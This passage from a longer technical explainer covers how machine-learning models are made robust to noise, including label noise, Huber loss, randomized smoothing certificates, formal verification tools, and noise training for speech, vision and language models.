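- Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves versions for inputs with more frequent extreme values, mixed sources, several outputs, and examples that depend on earlier ones, as in a time series. In the last case the rate √(nd/p) stays the same, but the theorem needs more data.
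- von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a version for classifiers, with the average margin in place of L.

A classifier that fits noisy labels has an average margin of at most about √(p/(nd)) when d is large and p is at least n. With n = 10,000, d = 100 and p = 10,000, that is about 0.1. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger margins and higher test accuracy. von Berg and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and state that their results give no explicit bound on the error when the distributions differ.

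### Training data with wrong answers

Developers can also make training less sensitive to wrong labels. How well this works depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

Random errors partly cancel out. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random. An input that always belongs to one class then has the correct label 90% of the time. A model trained on enough of these labels gives probabilities that are too close to 50%, but the more likely class still gets more than 50%, so the model's decisions are still correct.

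Systematic errors in the labels don't cancel out. If doctors overlook 30% of the cases of a disease, a patient who has the disease with probability p is labeled "ill" with probability 0.7p. A model trained on these labels then predicts the disease only when p is above 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. More data with the same error would not correct this threshold. The test labels usually contain the same error, so the test score doesn't reveal it.

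In regression, a single large error can change the fitted model a lot, because squared error grows with the square of the error's size. Suppose five people estimate the calories in a dish as 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, but somebody types the last estimate as 5,200. The value that minimizes the total squared error is the mean, which rises from 500 to 1,436.

The Huber loss limits the influence of such outliers. For an error r and a chosen threshold k it is

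- r²/2 if |r| ≤ k
- k|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k.

For errors larger than k, the loss grows linearly, so an outlier pulls on the prediction no harder than an error of size k. With k = 50, the best prediction m satisfies (480 − m) + (490 − m) + (500 − m) + (510 − m) + 50 = 0, which gives m = 507.5. If the mistyped value had been 52,000, m would be the same, but the mean would rise to 10,796.

The Huber loss doesn't help if every estimate is 20% too low. In a regression with inputs, an example with an extreme input can still tilt the fitted line, because the loss limits the error but not the input, and the example's pull on a weight is the product of the two. The Huber loss also doesn't help when a network is large enough to fit every label exactly, because every loss function is at its minimum when all the training errors are zero. The developer then needs to add regularisation or stop training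 early.

Reweighting gives more weight to reliable labels. If one group of labellers makes errors with a standard deviation of 20 calories and another with 100, the best weights are proportional to 1/20² and 1/100², a ratio of 25 to 1. Developers who don't know which labels are reliable can give less weight to examples with a high loss, but this also reduces the weight of atypical inputs, whose labels are hard to predict even when they are correct.

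Data cleaning looks for wrong labels. One common method trains a model on part of the data and flags each remaining example whose label differs from the model's prediction. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong and another 300 examples are correctly labelled but atypical. If the method flags 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, it flags 180 of each. Deleting all the flagged examples would remove more than half of the atypical ones, so it is better to have a person check the flagged examples. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by inspecting the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified. They also found that removing wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust to attacks.

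These methods only bring a model closer to the one that correct labels would have produced, so they don't prepare it for noisy inputs. In the earlier example of y = 2x, the model trained on correct labels has a slope of 2, which is too steep for a noisy sensor. Noise training flattens the slope but doesn't correct the labels. If every label were 20% too low, the slope would already be 1.6 instead of 2, and noise training would reduce it further to 1.28.

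## Can robustness to noise be guaranteed?

A developer can guarantee that a model's output will stay the same, or move by no more than a set amount, for every input change within stated limits. For photographs, these limits usually allow much smaller changes than ordinary sensor noise causes. The guarantee can hold even when the model's output is wrong.

### Tests, statistical bounds and proofs

Suppose a developer adds Gaussian noise to 3,000 randomly chosen photographs from the food app's users, and the app names every dish correctly. As a test result, this covers only those 3,000 noisy photographs. It also supports a statistical bound on the error rate for photographs nobody has tested. If the app were wrong on more than 0.1% of them, a run of 3,000 right answers would have a probability below 5%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%. The bound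 holds only for the same mix of photographs and the same noise, and it allows occasional failures. (The θ-robustness of Levene and Harris is a similar bound on average error.)

A proof of robustness covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. According to ISO/IEC, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. A formal method ends with a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

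Tests are especially weak evidence that a model is robust to attackers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when one attack fails, another might still succeed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier, called the base model, into a new one with a guarantee:

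1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy with the base model.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

Suppose the base model assigns the winning class to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote keeps the same winner after any change to the input shorter than

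R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the remaining votes are split among several classes, a more general formula gives a larger radius.

The proof compares the noisy copies of the original input with those of the changed one. If the change is small compared with σ, the two sets of copies overlap heavily, so the vote can't shift much. The base model that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that model, a change of length r lowers the top answer's share of the vote from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to no less than 75%, and the share can't fall to 50% until the length reaches 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone, because the flat-boundary model changes its answer just beyond R.

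A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each value by less than half a step on a 256-step scale. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 3.9, so a noisy photograph is far outside the radius around the clean one. The theorem is therefore mainly useful against worst-case changes. For random noise, p is often more informative than R, because it measures how often the base model gives the same answer at noise level σ.

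Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee combines a proof with a statistical bound. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound for p. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the class and a radius. Otherwise, it abstains. The chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1%.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies computing time as the method's main weakness. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Classifying a photograph without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with about 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

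### Why smoothing needs noise training

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises that the theorem applies to any classifier without modification. However, a classifier trained only on clean images usually makes a poor base model. At σ = 0.5 the noisy copies look very different from its training images, so the votes may be spread across classes or go mostly to a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base model on images with the same level of Gaussian noise as in the vote. This raises the share of votes for the correct class, which increases the radius.

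For a given p, doubling σ doubles the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p and accuracy. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A photograph counts as certified only if the answer is correct and the radius is at least the value in the first column.

| Required radius | Best σ | Certified | Correct on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
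| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit for p stays slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.95, so a radius of 1 requires more noise.

### An interval for regression

Voting doesn't work for a model that estimates calories, because nearly every noisy copy of the input produces a different number. The outputs can be averaged instead, but a single extreme output can shift an average by any amount, so a guarantee needs further information, such as known limits on the outputs. Suppose the model can output anything from 0 to 2,000 calories and its average over the noisy copies is 500. These facts guarantee only that the average will stay between about 240 and 861 calories when the input changes by half of σ.

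Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. For any number t, each output is either at most t or above it, which makes two classes. The argument for classifiers therefore limits how much the share of outputs below t can change. It follows that after a change of length r, the new median lies between the old percentiles

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ).

For r = σ/2 these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the calorie outputs are Gaussian with mean 500 and standard deviation 40, the new median lies between 480 and 520. This interval is much narrower than the one for the average because it depends on how closely the outputs agree rather than on the most extreme output possible.

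Classification gives a radius because the vote changes only when the winning class's share falls to one half, and the developer can calculate how large a change to the input that takes. In regression, the median has no such threshold and may move slightly after any change, so each size of change gives an interval for the median. To get a radius, someone has to choose a tolerance δ for how far the median may move. In the example, a tolerance of 20 calories gives a radius of σ/2, and 40 calories gives σ.

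Chiang and colleagues applied the method to object detectors by treating the corner coordinates of each predicted box as regression outputs. Smoothing lowered the average precision of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, from 48.7 to about 32 out of 100. The guaranteed precision under changes of up to 0.36 was only about 4. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by just 1.1%, so the detector is probably much more robust than the guarantee implies.

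They put a denoising network in front of the detector instead of retraining it on noisy images. Without that network, precision was 9.5 and guaranteed precision was 0.4. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) lists not needing to retrain the model as the main advantage of smoothed regression. But the detector's results show that the guarantee may be worth little if the model can't handle the added noise.

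### Newer guarantees for regression

Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose an accepted range of outputs and the probability P with which an output must fall inside it. If a noisy copy of the original input gives an accepted output with probability p, the radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.95 and P = 0.8, it is 0.40. At P = 0.5 the formula is the same as for a classifier with two classes, "accepted" and "not accepted".

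This radius applies to the output for a single noisy copy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues combine the outputs for many copies by discarding the highest and lowest outputs, a share α at each end, and averaging the rest. Suppose each of 50 outputs has a 90% chance of being acceptable, and a single bad one could ruin the average. The chance that all 50 are acceptable is 0.5%, but discarding 20% at each end guarantees an acceptable average with 99% probability. The researchers tested the method on a system that works out a camera's position from a photograph. Photographs with poor lighting, awkward angles or blocked views received little or no guarantee.

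Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object that these guarantees centre the accepted range on the base model's output, although the user receives the smoothed one. They also argue that sorting outputs into accepted and rejected discards useful information. Their own method limits how far the smoothed average can move. Its simplest version needs only the variance C of the outputs over the noisy copies:

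R = σ √ln(1 + δ²/C).

In the calorie example, with C = 40² and δ = 20, the radius is 0.47σ, close to the median's 0.5σ. This calculation uses a measured variance instead of an assumption about the largest and smallest possible outputs. Including the slope of the smoothed model usually gives a larger radius, which is exact for a linear model.

In estimating the angle of rotated digits to within 10 degrees, the full method had an average radius of 0.21, compared with 0.12 for the trimmed average. In estimating people's ages to within six years, the radii were 2.15 and 0.82. In a separate test on the digits, an attack needed changes that were on average 3.4 times as long as the guaranteed radius. This average excludes 18 images on which the attack found nothing within its search limit.

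However, the attack succeeded inside the radius for two of the 100 digits. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error. Their confidence limits become exact only as the number of noisy copies approaches infinity, whereas the limits for a classifier's vote hold for any number of copies.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Formal verification examines the original model instead of a smoothed version. According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), it needs access to the model's structure and weights and works efficiently only for some types of model.

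VeriGB, the tool that Einziger and colleagues built for gradient boosted trees, translates a model into a logical formula. It passes the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exist. The question depends on the task:

- For a regressor: is there an input x′, with every value within ε of x, whose prediction differs from that for x by at least δ?
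- For a classifier: is there such an input x′ with a different predicted class?

A "yes" comes with a counterexample. A "no" proves that the model is (ε, δ)-robust or ε-robust at x.

Suppose a model predicts house prices by adding the outputs of two trees. The first gives $400,000 below 2,000 square feet and $450,000 above. The second gives $60,000 below 1,900 square feet and nothing above. The model predicts $400,000 for a house of 1,950 square feet. If the area may change by up to 160 square feet, the first tree's output can rise by $50,000 and the second's by $60,000. Together these come to $110,000, which exceeds a tolerance of $100,000. But no house is both above 2,000 and below 1,900 square feet, so the prediction can rise by at most $60,000. A solver takes such conflicts into account. A faster method that treats each tree separately would give $110,000, a correct upper limit on the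 rise that doesn't show whether the tolerance holds.

Einziger and colleagues used the same ε and δ on real house sales. Models with more trees or deeper trees were less robust, though all had similar accuracy. The solver had ten minutes for each house. It always finished for models with fewer than 500 trees, but ran out of time in 16% of cases with 500 trees.

Classifying handwritten digits was harder. The table shows results for 200 MNIST digits when every pixel may change by one step on a 256-step scale.

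| Tree depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 95.6% | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 95.8% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The most accurate model has the smallest share of answers proved robust, but it may not be the least robust. The solver proved 15% of its answers robust and ran out of time on another 60%, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. Comparing the models with trees of depth 4 and depth 20 is fairer, because they have nearly equal accuracy and few timeouts. The model with shallower trees is clearly more robust.

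A model could be highly confident in a prediction that was not robust. One model was 95% confident that an image showed a 1, but after a barely visible change to the image, the model was 90% confident that it showed a 7.

### The reach of verification tools in 2026

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. Verification tools now attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 tools faced 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, as they had in the previous year's contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

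The networks ranged from tiny ones built to test the tools, with as few as 100 weights, to an image classifier with 138 million. They included collision-avoidance systems, small vision transformers and networks for predicting maintenance. The largest network had 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. These figures describe the problems the tools attempted and don't include how many they solved. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

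The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on the values in each layer and carries them forward to the output. If the final limits are too loose for a proof, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines several such techniques. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Some entrants used methods that do not prove robustness. NNV includes a method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox searches for the most extreme outputs by sampling, so it can wrongly report that a model is safe.

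A correct proof about a network may not hold exactly for the program that runs it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations, and two programs can do so differently for the same network. An input very close to a limit may therefore break a requirement on one machine and meet it on another. The 2026 rules accept a counterexample as disproving a rival tool's proof only if, when the organisers run the network, it meets every condition exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 earns points but doesn't count against the rival.

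### Changes outside the limits, and stable errors

A guarantee doesn't cover changes outside its stated set, even if they look harmless. Making a mid-grey photograph 5% darker changes each value by 0.025, but the whole change has a length of about 9.7, 15 times the radius of 0.64. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness for security, describes smoothing guarantees as covering additive changes. Fog or a small rotation can be written as numbers added to the pixels, but the resulting change is usually far longer than the radius. A developer can instead use a verifier to check rotations of up to 5 degrees, but that proof won't cover fog.

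Most of these guarantees also apply only near a particular input, so the developer has to run the procedure again on each new input or use the test photographs to estimate how often a guarantee will be available. That estimate again provides a statistical bound.

A guarantee of stability also does not make an answer correct. An app that always answers "pizza" has an unlimited radius on every photograph. Certified accuracy accounts for this in testing by counting only correct answers, but a user's photograph has no label to check against. Similarly, the calorie model's output can be guaranteed to stay between 480 and 520 even if the dish contains 700 calories.

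## Do large pretrained models still need noise training?

Speech recognition models pretrained on varied, naturally noisy recordings transcribe speech with mild background noise almost as accurately as clean speech, so noise training has little left to improve. They still make many errors in heavy noise, and further training on speech with added noise usually reduces these errors, sometimes by half. Large models also lose accuracy on damaged images and text, but few recent tests measure how much noise training would help.

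### Collected noise and added noise

Pretraining means training a model on a very large, general dataset before fine-tuning, which adapts it to a particular task. Much of this data comes from the web and includes speech recorded in kitchens, photographs taken in bad light and mistyped words. A pretrained model therefore learns from noisy inputs even if nobody adds noise.

Noise in collected data can include conditions that are hard to imitate. Mixing traffic noise into a studio recording leaves the voice unchanged, but people beside a real road speak louder, and their phones compress the sound. A large dataset can also contain many examples of rare conditions. If one hour in 1,000 is extremely noisy, 680,000 hours of audio contain 680 such hours.

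Added noise gives the developer more control than collected noise. The correct answer comes from the clean recording, while a transcript from the web is most likely to be wrong where the noise is worst. The developer can also choose the noise level, repeat one sentence with many different noises, and keep the noise unrelated to the answer. Collected noise may be related to the answer, as in the earlier example of emotions recorded against different backgrounds.

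### Speech recognition by noise level

Developers have long trained speech recognisers on recordings from many noise conditions, with some of the noise real and some added artificially. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which learned from web audio and its accompanying transcripts. In OpenAI's tests, recognisers trained mainly on audiobooks made fewer errors than Whisper when there was little noise, but more in loud pub noise.

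NVIDIA's recognisers Canary and Parakeet are more recent, and Canary was trained on about 1.7 million hours of speech, much of it naturally noisy, such as YouTube videos and parliamentary debates with live interpreters. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports both models' word error rates (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) on English audiobooks with added music and other noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 decibels the audio is practically clean, and at −5 decibels the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

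| Model | 100 dB | 25 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 1.92% | 1.96% | 2.15% | 4.82% | 12.21% |
| Canary | 2.18% | 2.01% | 2.29% | 5.08% | 19.38% |

At 10 decibels the two models lose only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Canary does slightly better at 25 decibels than on clean speech, which its developers attribute to the noise in its training data. Parakeet learned from the same collection of recordings but shows no such improvement, so this explanation is uncertain. The developers did not train a version without the noisy recordings for comparison.

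Broad pretraining doesn't make every system equally robust. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares two ways of answering spoken questions. A pipeline transcribes the speech with Whisper and passes the text to a language model. An end-to-end model processes the sound directly. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, one pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2% accuracy across several tasks, while end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7% on two of those tasks.

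On one of these tasks, judging whether a statement is positive or negative, a Gemini model was 90.4% accurate on clean speech, 2.0 points above the pipeline. In the chatter, its accuracy fell to 80.2%, 5.6 points below the pipeline. The paper attributes the pipeline's robustness to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. A language model can also often work out what a sentence means when a few words in the transcript are wrong.

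A low word error rate also doesn't show how a model handles recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports tests on recordings of noise alone, in which four strong recognisers invented text for 25% to 36% of the files. A model designed to estimate how uncertain the signal is, and to use that estimate to guide its text output, did so for 4.5%.

### Adding noise to a pretrained recogniser

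Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under Noise*, tested whether Whisper benefits from noise training. They adapted it to Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages that it initially transcribed very badly, using about 60 hours of speech for each. They trained one version on clean recordings and another on recordings mixed with sounds such as sirens and traffic. The test used eight kinds of sound not used in training. The table shows word error rates in percent for Large-v3, the most accurate of the four Whisper models they tried.

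| Language | Fine-tuning data | Clean | 10 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB | −20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundanese | clean | 3.72 | 4.94 | 12.80 | 79.05 | 107.27 |
| Sundanese | noisy | 4.10 | 5.07 | 9.30 | 32.23 | 65.07 |
| Javanese | clean | 21.14 | 25.48 | 41.02 | 98.30 | 119.07 |
| Javanese | noisy | 22.50 | 25.16 | 35.18 | 68.47 | 219.07 |

Noise training made little difference at 10 decibels, helped a great deal at −10, and slightly raised the error on clean speech. By the break-even formula used earlier for classifiers, noise training lowers the average error for Sundanese if more than about 10% of recordings are at 0 decibels and the rest are clean. For Javanese, the threshold is about 19%.

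Pranida and colleagues conclude that noise training consistently gave the best average results, but in Javanese it raised the error at the highest noise level from 119% to 219%. An empty transcript would have an error of 100%, so the model was writing large amounts of wrong text, possibly because training included recordings at −20 decibels with their full transcripts. If the speech is inaudible, such examples teach a model to produce words it has no evidence for. But the same training lowered the Sundanese error at that level, so this can't be the whole explanation.

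How a model learns from noisy data can matter more than the data itself. In *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Kim (2025) studied recognisers that combine sound with video of the speaker's lips. Kim started with AV-HuBERT, a model already pretrained on 1,759 hours of video with added audio noise, and trained it further before the final fine-tuning. This extra training used about 2% as much compute as the original pretraining.

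In this extra round, a "student" network receives damaged inputs, such as a voice drowned in chatter or a mouth hidden by an object. A "teacher" network, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, receives the clean versions. The student learns to predict the teacher's internal values for each damaged frame. In Kim's final method, called CAV2vec, it predicts the values for clean sound from damaged video, and the values for clean video from damaged sound. The added loss is

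Σ ‖s(Ṽ)ₜ − g(A)ₜ‖² + Σ ‖s(Ã)ₜ − g(V)ₜ‖²,

where s is the student, g the teacher, A the sound and V the video. The tilde marks a damaged input, and each sum covers the damaged frames t. In ordinary noise training the target is only the transcript, whereas here the student gets a detailed target for every damaged frame, 25 times a second.

The table shows average word error rates over four kinds of audio noise at five levels, with objects, blur or noise in the video.

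| Extra training before fine-tuning | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No damaged data | 6.0–6.2% |
| Damaged data with the existing training methods | 5.8% |
| Predicting clean sound and video together | 5.3% |
| Predicting each from the other (CAV2vec) | 5.1% |

Damaged data alone reduced the error by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the prediction task reduced it by a further 0.7 points. All the models also learned from damaged data during fine-tuning, which may be why adding more of it before fine-tuning helped so little. The gain depends on having both sound and video. With sound alone, CAV2vec's error in background chatter was 35.2%, compared with 35.8% for AV-HuBERT.

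When Kim damaged 90% of each recording's sound instead of 30–50%, and 70% of its video instead of 10–50%, the average error fell further, from 5.1% to 4.7%. The error on clean recordings rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%.

### Damaged images

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 models that accept text, images and sound together. They took 273 multiple-choice questions and damaged one kind of input at a time. The table shows accuracy on undamaged inputs, in percent, and the drop in percentage points at the most severe of four levels of damage.

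| Model | Clean | Typos | Missing words | Image noise | Muted sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 65.5 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 15.7 | 9.6 |

Image noise lowered accuracy by 11.6 points on average in the six proprietary models and by 11.3 points in the other eight, although the proprietary models were more accurate on clean inputs. Low resolution and out-of-focus blur did almost no harm. Muting sound probably lowers accuracy more than measured, because annotators removed more than half of the muted recordings as impossible to interpret, which left the easier questions. With so few questions, differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

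When Kang and colleagues combined heavy image noise with damaged text, all 14 models did worse with slightly damaged text than with badly damaged text. Perhaps models rely on text that looks mostly intact even when it misleads them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Many vision-language models have greater weaknesses than noise. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, turning images upside down lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions caused at their strongest. The strongest shot noise lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points and that of the Qwen models by about 5. Saxena and colleagues recommend training on resized, distorted and flipped images. Training with Gaussian noise would not replace this.

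Saxena and colleagues found that models usually tolerate compression, but *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) reports that JPEG compression and motion blur sharply reduce performance. The difference may be partly due to the tasks, because Velayuthan and Tavakkoli also score written captions, which can lose detail even when the loss is too small to change a multiple-choice answer.

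Corrupted inputs can also make a model's predictions less reliable without lowering its accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that mild corruption sometimes raises accuracy, even as the model assigns less probability to answers it previously got right.

### Misspelled and shortened text

Before large language models, noise training was a standard remedy for misspellings. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which common neural networks did much worse on noisy text, and training on such text reduced the drop in performance. Large language models can learn from the many misspellings in web text, but they still lose accuracy on misspelled input.

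How much accuracy a model loses to typos depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a typo rate of 10% hardly affected Qwen's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematical word problems, its accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. The paper concludes that typos harm reasoning more than classification, but comparing these two results exaggerates the difference because the typo rates are so far apart. Some difference would make sense, because errors build up over several steps. If typos lower the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting all five steps of a problem right falls from 95% to 77%.

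Random letter changes are also a poor imitation of typing errors in some languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most studies concentrate on English. Japanese and Chinese users often type the sound of a word and let software convert it into characters, so a typing mistake can produce a correctly written but wrong word. Speech recognisers also make this kind of error.

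In *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance*, Gholamian, Romani and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to abbreviate product descriptions and remove words from them, as often happens in customs data. Language models such as GPT-4, given instructions and sometimes a few examples, were considerably more robust to these changes than a smaller model fine-tuned on clean descriptions. The smaller model wasn't trained on shortened descriptions, so the study doesn't show that pretraining beats noise training. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage on text it had altered.

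### Noise in word embeddings

NEFTune, a method from 2023, adds noise to a language model's word embeddings during fine-tuning. For a text of L tokens (words or parts of words) with d numbers in each embedding, it adds

(α/√(Ld)) · u

to every number, where u is a fresh random value between −1 and 1. The scaling keeps the total length of the noise at about α/√3 for texts of any length. With α = 5, 100 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, the noise in each number has a standard deviation of only about 0.0045.

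In the original tests, the language model LLaMA-2-7B was trained to follow instructions using the Alpaca dataset. A judge model preferred its answers to those of a reference model 65% of the time with NEFTune and 30% without it. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The answers also became longer with NEFTune, which may explain part of the preference.

These tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show that NEFTune makes a model robust to misspellings. There is little reason to expect it to. Typing "pziza" for "pizza" replaces one token with several others, each with its own embedding, which is a far larger change than NEFTune's noise. Adding typos to the training text is a more promising way to make a model robust to them.

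### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data can undo some of the benefit of varied pretraining. Canary's developers fine-tuned it on 15,000 hours of higher-quality data, split equally among languages. Its error fell from 11.03% to 8.69% on FLEURS, which has fairly clean recordings, but rose from 8.31% to 10.33% on CoVoST2, whose recordings are noisier and more spontaneous. The developers suspect that the model became too specialised in clear speech.

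To remedy this, they moved gradually from the original mixture of sources to an even one over 10,000 training steps, so that higher-quality recordings became more common. The error on CoVoST2 then rose only to 8.85%, and the error on FLEURS fell further to 8.40%. This avoided about three quarters of the earlier rise in CoVoST2 error without any added noise.

Whisper fine-tuned on Javanese may be a more extreme example. After fine-tuning on clean recordings, the Large-v3-Turbo version had an error of 24% on clean speech but 72% when the noise had a hundredth of the power of the speech (20 decibels). The error at that noise level was only 25% when fine-tuning included noisy recordings, or used clean recordings with parts of the sound masked at random. The Sundanese version showed no such jump in error, so the Javanese result may instead come from a fault in one training run.

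Fine-tuning can have a similar effect on image models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 84 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, in which fine-tuning could weaken a helpful tendency to rely on shapes. Developers should therefore test on noisy inputs before and after fine-tuning, because a model's score on clean inputs can improve even when it becomes less robust.

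### Is scale enough?

The claim that scale is enough covers both larger models and more varied data. The evidence that larger models are more robust is weak. Parakeet, with 0.6 billion weights, makes fewer errors in heavy noise than Canary, which has about a billion. Saxena and colleagues measured how often a corruption reduced a model's accuracy by more than a tenth. The rate was 3.8% for both the 4-billion-weight and the 30-billion-weight Qwen3-VL, and 9.8%, 8.3% and 9.0% for three InternVL models of increasing size. In *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions with images, the two most robust models had 8 billion and 72 billion weights.

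The case for varied data is stronger, but it doesn't make targeted training redundant. Kim also trained models from scratch on 433 hours of video, and CAV2vec lowered their error from 10.5% to 8.8%, or by 16%. In models that started from AV-HuBERT, which had an additional 1,326 hours of training data, CAV2vec lowered the error from 6.2% to 5.1%, or by 18%. Pretraining reduced the error more than CAV2vec did, but the relative benefit of CAV2vec stayed about the same. AV-HuBERT's pretraining also used far more computing time and already included added noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the additional data.

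A direct test would train the same large model with and without its naturally noisy recordings, and then add noise training to both. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, a sensible approach is to measure a pretrained model's errors at the noise levels expected in use and add noise training only if the errors are too high.

### Predicting numbers

Pretraining is less likely to replace noise training for models that predict numbers from tables. Unlike a photograph or a recording, a single sensor reading does not show how noisy it is, and pretraining on other tables can't reveal which sensor produced it. In the earlier example with y = 2x, a model therefore can't tell from a new reading alone whether to use a slope of 2 or 1.6.

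The pretrained model TabPFN learns about a new task from example rows that the user supplies with the row to be predicted. If the example rows come from the same noisy sensor as the new reading, their flattened relation between reading and answer should lead the model to a slope near 1.6 without any special training. If they come from a laboratory instrument and the new reading comes from a noisy sensor, the model will probably use a slope near 2, which is too steep. The user could correct this by adding noise to the example rows, which amounts to noise training without changing any weights. These predictions come from theory, and the TabPFN study described earlier did not test noisy inputs.

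Pretrained forecasting models can detect noise more easily because they receive a series of past readings. If a quantity normally changes slowly, rapid jumps between readings suggest a noisy sensor, and a model could learn to smooth them. But the jumps may be real, as in electricity demand, in which case smoothing would remove information needed for the forecast.
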